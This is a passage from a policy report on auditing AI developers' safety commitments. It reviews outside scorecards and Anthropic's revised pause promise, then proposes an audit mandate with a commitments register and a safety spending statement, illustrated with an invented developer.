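| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon and Meta | 66.7% |
| Average of all 16 | 53.3% |
| Apple | 13.3% |

Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, so the comparison is a little harsh on it.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 got nothing. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 per cent in their summary and 22.9 per cent in their results. The lower figure must be right, because the commitment has three indicators and none of the other five companies got all three. Together they earned at most ten of the 48 available points, or 20.8 per cent.

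These scores measure what companies publish, which can differ a lot from what they do. The companies had promised public reporting under only one of the eight commitments, and a company with excellent security has some reason to keep the details to itself, so it may score too low. Scores can also be too high, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also did something that undermined them. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Some companies also passed the indicators on labelling AI-generated images and sound because they made no models that produce either.

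The indicator closest to spending measured whether a company empowered its trust and safety teams. To pass, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources, authority over risks, or both. Only Google and Inflection passed. OpenAI failed despite its 20 per cent pledge and its first place overall. The total also gives every indicator equal weight, so a company loses as many points for lacking a public education programme as for lacking a programme to detect insider threats.

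In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, sixteen companies, later joined by four more, promised to publish a safety framework by a summit in France in February 2025. Outsiders could check this promise more easily, by looking at the companies' websites. By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, some of them late. But a company could meet the deadline with a poor document.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling and colleagues, 2025) scored those 12 documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. This scoring is closer to an adequacy assessment than a compliance audit.

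For the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute used public material and a questionnaire to gather evidence on eight companies under 35 indicators. A panel of outside experts then graded the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

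Journalists and investors can easily use a single letter grade, but the index also grades matters such as a company's stance on regulation, so a low grade does not mean that the company broke a promise. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so readers have reason to read the evidence behind each grade. A company that answers the questionnaire gives the panel more to credit, but the panel cannot check the answers against the company's files.

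Outside scoring works well for finding vague or missing promises, but it can rarely establish that a company kept a promise about its internal conduct. The campaigners at Not For Private Gain (2026) face the same limit in reviewing OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general, because they have to rely on public information.

### Anthropic's changed promise to pause

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Like a state guarantee, the promise would become expensive only if its condition came true.

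Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that a pause by one company would do little good if less careful rivals carried on. The new policy adds published roadmaps of planned safety work and regular reports on the risks from Anthropic's models.

The argument has some force, since a pause by one company might hand the lead to another. But the original promise was supposed to withstand competitive pressure, and the people who relied on it had no say in the change.

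The new version is also harder to audit. Under the old one, an auditor had to judge whether Anthropic's safeguards were good enough for its next model, which is difficult, but the evidence was inside the company. Now the auditor would also have to judge whether Anthropic was significantly ahead, which depends on unreleased models at OpenAI, Google and elsewhere that the auditor would have no right to see. The roadmaps and risk reports are easier to check, because an auditor can compare a planned date with what happened.

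A compliance audit might not have caught Anthropic's withdrawal of its best-known safety promise. California's SB 53 and the July text of the FRONTIER Act both let a developer make a material change to its framework if it publishes a justification within 30 days. An auditor would then test the company against the revised framework. Anthropic also keeps a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, for its legal duties in California, and treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. An auditor whose mandate covered only the statutory framework could give Anthropic a clean report for 2026 without mentioning the withdrawal.

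## What a mandate over AI developers would have to contain

A mandate for tracking both current and withdrawn safety commitments would need eleven clauses: who it covers, what the auditor examines, who appoints the auditor, the auditor's access, the standard of judgement, timing, reporting, publication, the duty to respond, sanctions, and review of the auditor. It would also need two documents that no AI law yet requires: a register of safety commitments and a statement of safety spending.

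No legislature has enacted or proposed the full design below, and nobody has tested it. It combines borrowing rules, existing AI laws and the evidence on audits.

### Coverage and subject

INTOSAI begins its definition of public debt by asking which entities take on debt and which obligations count as debt. An AI mandate similarly has to define which entities make safety promises and which statements count as promises.

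The coverage clause would include the developer and any company under common control with it that trains, tests, secures, runs or pays for the developer's models. The clause adapts Uganda's rule that state enterprises need the finance minister's agreement before they do anything that could leave the state with a debt. Without this clause, a group could move its risky work into a separate company, much as Mozambique's officials borrowed through three legally private companies.

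The FRONTIER Act's definition of "affiliate", in the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, might not cover a subsidiary that its parent owns directly, because each part of the definition refers to control through an intermediary. Illinois and California avoid this problem by covering both direct and indirect control. All three count affiliates' revenue toward the size threshold for developers, but they place their main safety duties on the developer alone. The best argument against wider coverage is cost, because a group like Google owns many businesses that have nothing to do with frontier models. Limiting the clause to affiliates that do the listed work would exempt most of those businesses.

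The audit would cover the register, the spending statement and the controls behind both. The US Government Accountability Office similarly audits federal debt by giving an opinion on a defined set of schedules. The auditor would also have to search for promises the developer had left off the register.

Developers may respond by promising less. The register should therefore have compulsory headings, such as testing, security and incident response, and a company with no promise under a heading would have to write "none". The FRONTIER Act would add further protection by requiring the Under Secretary for AI Security to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days and review them every year.

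### Appointment and access

A public body would draw each developer's auditor at random from a qualified pool for a fixed three-year term. Neither the developer nor a minister could dismiss the auditor early without publishing a specific reason, such as misconduct. These rules adapt the protection the Mexico Declaration recommends for heads of public audit offices, and guard against the false readings that auditors in Gujarat reported when factories chose and paid them.

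A levy on developers would pay for the audits. Illinois already does part of this by requiring each large developer to pay a proportionate share of the cost of administering the state's Act. If auditors were assigned at random, a biologist could be sent to a company whose main weakness is computer security, so the draw should include only auditors with the relevant skills.

The auditor would have a right of access to records, systems, staff and enough computing power to test the models. The developer would have 14 days to answer a request, the same limit that Ugandan banks have when the Auditor-General asks about a government account. The auditor would publish a list of the requests the developer refused. Kroll could not examine much of Mozambique's spending because it had no such rights.

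A mandate should protect any employee who answers an auditor's questions, including an accountant who knows how much compute the safety team received. The Illinois Act gives auditors access to "materials" but doesn't mention staff or systems. It protects employees who report certain dangers or breaches to state or federal officials or to managers, but not those who tell the auditor. California's law, in AGORA's copy, has the same gap, although it requires a developer accused of retaliation to meet a high standard of proof once the employee has shown a link between the report and the retaliation. The July text of the FRONTIER Act contains no whistleblower protection.

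Legal privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers confidential, could still limit the auditor's access. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, suggests that developers preparing for the Illinois audit review the role of privilege. Companies need private legal advice, but they should not be able to withhold a test log just because they sent a copy to a lawyer. The clause should protect the advice but give the auditor access to the underlying facts.

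The most serious objection to broad access is security, because a thief could bribe or hack each extra person who can reach a model's weights. A ban on copying should therefore cover the weights but not ordinary records such as release approvals.

### Judgement, timing and reports

The auditor would check only whether the company kept each of its commitments. A separate assessor would judge whether the safeguards were good enough. Portugal's audit judges similarly check that a loan is lawful without judging whether it is wise. Separating the two roles makes it harder for a company to advertise a clean compliance report as proof that its model is safe.

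A company could still pass an audit by keeping promises that are too weak, so lawmakers also need to decide how much a framework must contain. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces in carrying out its law. The only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one that the US standards institute NIST released in 2023, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October 2026 article by the campaign group Transparency Coalition.

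Audits would take place every year, and also within 30 days of a serious incident or an apparent breach of a registered commitment. Uganda similarly combines an annual audit with checks tied to particular events, such as a withdrawal of public money. A purely annual audit might examine a rushed release eleven months later, after the company had replaced the model. Even a prompt audit would come after the release, but the auditor would not approve models in advance, because it would then have its own decision to defend, as the US aviation regulator did with the 737 MAX. An official with emergency powers is better placed to stop an imminent danger.

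The auditor would send the full report to the developer, the regulator, the attorney general and a legislative committee on the same day. Uganda's Auditor-General reports to parliament, not to the finance minister who borrowed the money. Under the Illinois Act, the developer receives the report first and passes on a redacted copy. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, but its audit section does not require developers to hand them over. Sending the full report to more recipients increases the risk of leaks, so the most sensitive technical details belong in an annex that can be read only in a secure room.

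The auditor would write the public version, and the developer could propose redactions. An official would rule on disputed ones within 30 days. This would stop a developer from removing the most embarrassing parts of a report by calling them trade secrets. Publishing the findings follows the United Nations principles on responsible lending and borrowing, quoted by INTOSAI, under which governments should publicise the findings of debt audits. If a finding stopped being valid, the auditor would have to note this on the published report within a day. Rivals or attackers may still combine harmless-looking details from several reports, and no redaction rule can fully prevent that.

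### Replies, sanctions and checks on the auditor

A developer would have 14 days to accept each recommendation and set a completion date, or reject it and give reasons. The British government already replies in writing to each recommendation from the Public Accounts Committee. The European Union's Digital Services Act has a similar rule for large online platforms, whose mandatory audits Cooley compares to the one in Illinois. Under article 37, a platform has a month to explain how it will carry out an auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. This kind of duty makes a report harder to ignore, but companies may accept bad advice to avoid a public argument, so the auditor should record when a rejection was reasonable.

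Sanctions would depend on the developer's conduct. A developer that missed a deadline and reported it promptly would pay little or nothing, while one that made a false entry in the register would face a penalty linked to its revenue. A fixed maximum of $1 million is a small sum for the largest companies. For a developer that earned $5 billion over three years, a penalty of 3 per cent of average annual revenue would be $50 million.

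Borrowing law also suggests a sanction that doesn't depend on a prosecutor. Ugandan lenders check for parliament's approval because they cannot enforce a loan without it. An AI law could similarly bar public bodies from buying a developer's new models while it has an overdue audit finding, which would give government buyers a reason to check for one. A hospital or defence ministry might lose access to a useful model because of a minor lapse, so the ban should apply only to serious findings.

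Finally, somebody has to check the auditor, because registration and licensing control who may enter the market but don't ensure good work. Transparency Coalition reports that California's AB 1405 bans unregistered auditors from conducting AI audits, and that Virginia has asked a state commission to recommend a licensing law. In the United Kingdom, a commission made up mainly of members of parliament appoints the outside auditor of the National Audit Office. An AI mandate could have a separate team repeat a random fifth of the auditor's tests, as the researchers did in Gujarat, though scarce experts would then spend some of their time examining each other's work instead of the developers'.

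### The register of commitments

The register would list every promise the developer has made to do, fund or refrain from something for safety, whether in its framework, a government contract, a speech by its chief executive or a blog post. The table shows an example entry for Larkfield, an invented developer.

| Field | Equivalent for a public loan | Larkfield's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Terms of the agreement | An outside tester will finish testing each new frontier model for biological and cyber misuse before release |
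| Date | Date of signature | 10 January, in the safety framework |
| Trigger | For a guarantee, the borrower's default | First access by anyone outside Larkfield except the tester |
| Responsible officer | Accounting officer | Head of model safety, who can delay a release |
| Resources | Money set aside for repayment | $3 million, 500,000 chip-hours and four weeks of access |
| Status | Outstanding, paid or overdue | Not yet due |
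| Amendments | Changes to the repayment terms | None |

A mandate would have to hold developers to their safety promises whether or not they registered them, and treat failure to register a promise as a separate breach. Texas public bonds depend on registration for their legal effect, but copying that rule would backfire, because a developer would gain by not registering its promises.

Anyone who noticed a promise missing from the register could send it to the registrar with evidence that the company made it, and the company would have 14 days to add it or explain why it doesn't count. Promises made privately to staff would be harder to find, which is another reason to let employees talk to the auditor.

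INTOSAI advises auditors to check that a topic is auditable before they begin. The registrar would apply that test to each promise by asking whether two auditors with the same files would probably agree on whether the company had kept it. A promise such as "We take security seriously" would fail. The company could then rewrite it or let the registrar mark it "not auditable" on the public register, where customers and investors could see how many of the company's promises auditors can't check.

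Earlier versions would stay visible. A developer could strengthen a promise immediately but would have to give 30 days' notice before weakening one. Under the Californian and Illinois laws, a developer can instead change its framework first and publish its reasons up to 30 days later. Once the trigger had occurred, the developer could not weaken the promise for that event, just as a government cannot cancel a loan guarantee after the borrower defaults.

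This requirement would have put on record both Anthropic's promise to pause and its notice withdrawing that promise. Anthropic could still have withdrawn it, but the next audit report would have had to mention the change. Companies need some freedom to correct mistaken promises, and they would make none if the law made every promise permanent.

### The spending statement

The spending statement would show how much money, compute and staff time a developer devoted to safety each year. It would use the same categories for every company and list both the amounts allocated and the amounts used. The figures below are for Larkfield's compute, in millions of chip-hours, with older chips weighted by how much work they do.

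| Category | Allocated | Used |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities and behaviour | 6 | 5 |
| Research on alignment and control | 12 | 8 |
| Monitoring and safeguards | 20 | 20 |
| Security | 2 | 2 |
| Incident response, governance and outside audits | 1 | 1 |
| Measured extra cost of safety in mixed-purpose work | 4 | 4 |
| **Safety total** | **45** | **40** |
| Rest of the mixed-purpose work | 30 | 30 |
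| All other AI work | 325 | 330 |
| **Total** | **400** | **400** |

The denominator is all the compute that the group used to develop and run AI models during the year. It has to include running the models because the safety total includes monitoring them. Larkfield's safety share is therefore

40 ÷ 400 = 10 per cent

and it would have been 11.25 per cent if the safety teams had used everything allocated to them. The alignment researchers used only two-thirds of their allocation. An auditor would ask whether they had needed less or whether another team had taken the chips. At OpenAI, this table would have shown the Superalignment team's reported shortfall within a year.

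For mixed-purpose work, a company could count only the extra cost of the safety part, and only if it had measured that cost. It would report the rest on a separate line. Readers who thought all of it should count could add the 30 units and get 17.5 per cent. Publishing both figures is more honest than making a company assign a single purpose to every training run.

The statement would list compute in chip-hours as well as dollars, partly because affiliates can set the prices they charge each other. A cloud company that rents chips to its own AI laboratory could double the safety team's reported spending by doubling the internal price of the chips the team uses, but the team's chip-hours would stay the same.

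The finance chief would sign the statement, and any change of method would require new figures for the previous three years. Auditors should probably give only limited assurance at first, because few companies will have labelled their computer logs by purpose. They could move to reasonable assurance in the third year.

This follows the rule for borrowing, where a debt auditor needs an agreed definition of debt before deciding what to examine. Developers can fairly object to publishing total chip-hours, because a rival could use them to work out how large a model the company is training. The public version could give percentages instead, and only the auditor and the regulator would see the chip-hours.

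### How the existing laws compare

The California column combines SB 53, the state's safety law, with SB 813 and AB 1405, which cover auditors.

| Clause | Illinois SB 315 | California's laws | FRONTIER Act (July text) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Partial: no audit duty on affiliates | Partial: no audit duty on anyone | Partial: may omit directly owned affiliates | Partial: powers apply mainly to the model's provider |
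| Subject | Partial: lacks spending and most outside promises | Lacks a mandatory audit | Partial: lacks a separate check on spending and outside promises | Partial: lacks a check on voluntary promises |
| Appointment | Lacks independent appointment | Lacks a duty to appoint | Lacks independent appointment | Present: Commission evaluates or appoints experts |
| Access | Partial: lacks express access to staff and systems | Lacks a mandatory auditor's right | Present, but with broad restrictions for compliance auditors | Partial: lacks express power to interview staff |
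| Standard | Partial: lacks an adequacy test | Partial: penalises breach of a framework, but lacks an adequacy test | Present: compliance for all large developers, adequacy for the largest | Present: legal duties and systemic risk |
| Timing | Partial: yearly, but lacks audits after incidents | Lacks an audit timetable | Present for the largest developers | Lacks a yearly evaluation |
| Reporting | Partial: lacks direct reports to the state | Lacks mandatory audit reports | Partial: only licensed assessors report directly | Present: Commission runs the evaluation |
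| Publication | Partial: developer makes the redactions | Lacks published audits | Partial: lacks review of compliance audit redactions | Lacks routine publication |
| Duty to respond | Lacking | Lacking | Partial: only to licensed assessors | Partial: only to the Commission's requests and orders |
| Sanctions | Partial: none for ignoring recommendations | Partial: none for ignoring recommendations | Partial: none for inadequate safeguards alone | Present: linked to turnover |
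| Review of the auditor | Lacking | Partial: lacks routine repeat tests | Partial: repeat assessments are optional | Partial: courts review fines, but routine repeat tests are lacking |
| Commitments register | Lacking | Lacking | Lacking | Lacking |
| Spending statement | Lacking | Lacking | Lacking | Lacking |

The FRONTIER Act comes closest overall to meeting these requirements, but its strongest provisions apply only to the largest developers. The EU has better powers to compel developers but no fixed schedule for using them. Illinois requires regular audits but lets the developer choose the auditor. Combining the EU's method of appointing auditors with the Illinois timetable would improve either law, even without the two new documents.

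A developer subject to several of these laws could face repeated audits of the same files. Illinois sensibly lets its emergency management agency designate a federal law that requires equivalent audits and incident reports, and a developer can then comply with that law instead. A developer that does so but fails to meet the federal standard also violates the Illinois Act. The federal government would have to accept this arrangement too, because the July text of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from enforcing their own new audit duties.

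### One commitment from promise to follow-up

Larkfield registers its commitment on 10 January. On 20 April, its head of model safety asks for the computers that the outside tester will need. The launch team is using them, so the tester doesn't get access until 18 May. The tests take four weeks, but Larkfield gives the new model to 40 customers as a "preview" on 1 June and marks the commitment as kept.

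The tester finishes on 15 June, two weeks late, and reports a weakness in the protections against cyberattacks. Larkfield repairs it on 22 June, after customers have had the vulnerable model for three weeks.

Under California's SB 53 or the Illinois Act, Larkfield would have had to summarise in its release report how far outside evaluators were involved. Larkfield could truthfully write that testing was under way. If its framework contained the promise, the attorney general could seek a penalty, but California doesn't require an auditor to look for the breach. The Illinois auditor might find the breach a year later and still conclude that Larkfield had "substantially complied".

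Under the proposed mandate, the tester enters the completion date in the register on 16 June. The date is later than the release, so an audit begins. The auditor compares the customer logs with the tester's report and interviews the head of model safety alone. On 16 July the auditor reports three findings:

- Larkfield broke its commitment by releasing the model two weeks before testing ended.
- The register entry marked "kept" was false.
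- The tester received 300,000 of the promised 500,000 chip-hours.

The auditor does not decide whether the model was too dangerous to release, which is a question for an adequacy assessor.

Larkfield replies on 30 July. It accepts the dates but argues that the preview was not a release because the customers were helping to evaluate the model. That argument might work under the state laws, which don't treat a model as deployed if a company shares it mainly for development or evaluation. It fails under the register because the trigger was first access by anyone except the tester. Larkfield also promises that, by 30 September, its systems will block any release that lacks the tester's signature.

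On 6 August the auditor accepts the planned repair, rejects the argument about the preview, and refers the false entry to the attorney general. The auditor must refer false entries, so it cannot drop the matter to stay on good terms with Larkfield. The attorney general receives the report but not the interview notes, and has to gather evidence independently. The attorney general finds an email in which a manager told staff to mark the commitment as kept, and sues for a penalty and a corrected entry.

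In October the auditor returns and tries to release a dummy model without a signature. Larkfield's website blocks the release, but a cloud company with the same owner lets it through. The register entry changes to "partly repaired", and the auditor sets a new date. If the mandate had covered only the developer, the auditor would have had no right to test the cloud company.

### One body or several

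If a single regulator held every power, it could fine Larkfield in July without a referral. It would have all the files, and Larkfield would deal with one set of officials. But that regulator would also have accepted the promise's wording and assigned the auditor, so finding fault with either would embarrass it. The head of model safety might have said less in an interview with the body that could fine the company. If the regulator's chief wanted to protect Larkfield, they could accept the argument about the preview and close the case, and nobody else would have the evidence to challenge the decision.

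Dividing the powers helps only if the bodies can act without waiting for each other. Suppose that each body does its job properly 80 per cent of the time and that their failures are unrelated. If a registrar, an auditor and an attorney general must all act in turn, the chance that the case succeeds is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51 per cent

This is worse than the single regulator's 80 per cent. If two bodies could each pursue the whole case alone, the chance that at least one did so would be

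1 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 96 per cent

In practice, failures are often related, for example when one party controls every office, so the second figure is too optimistic. The comparison still shows why a chain of separate bodies can be weaker than one body. Mozambique had several such bodies, and each depended on someone else to send it the loans.

The mandate therefore needs alternative routes for when one body does not act. If the registrar ignored Larkfield's late test, the tester could tell the auditor directly. If the attorney general declined to sue, they would have to give the legislative committee a written reason, and the committee could question them and Larkfield in public. These routes would take time and lead to some duplicate document requests. A shared case file would reduce the duplication, but it would have to exclude the auditor's confidential interview notes.
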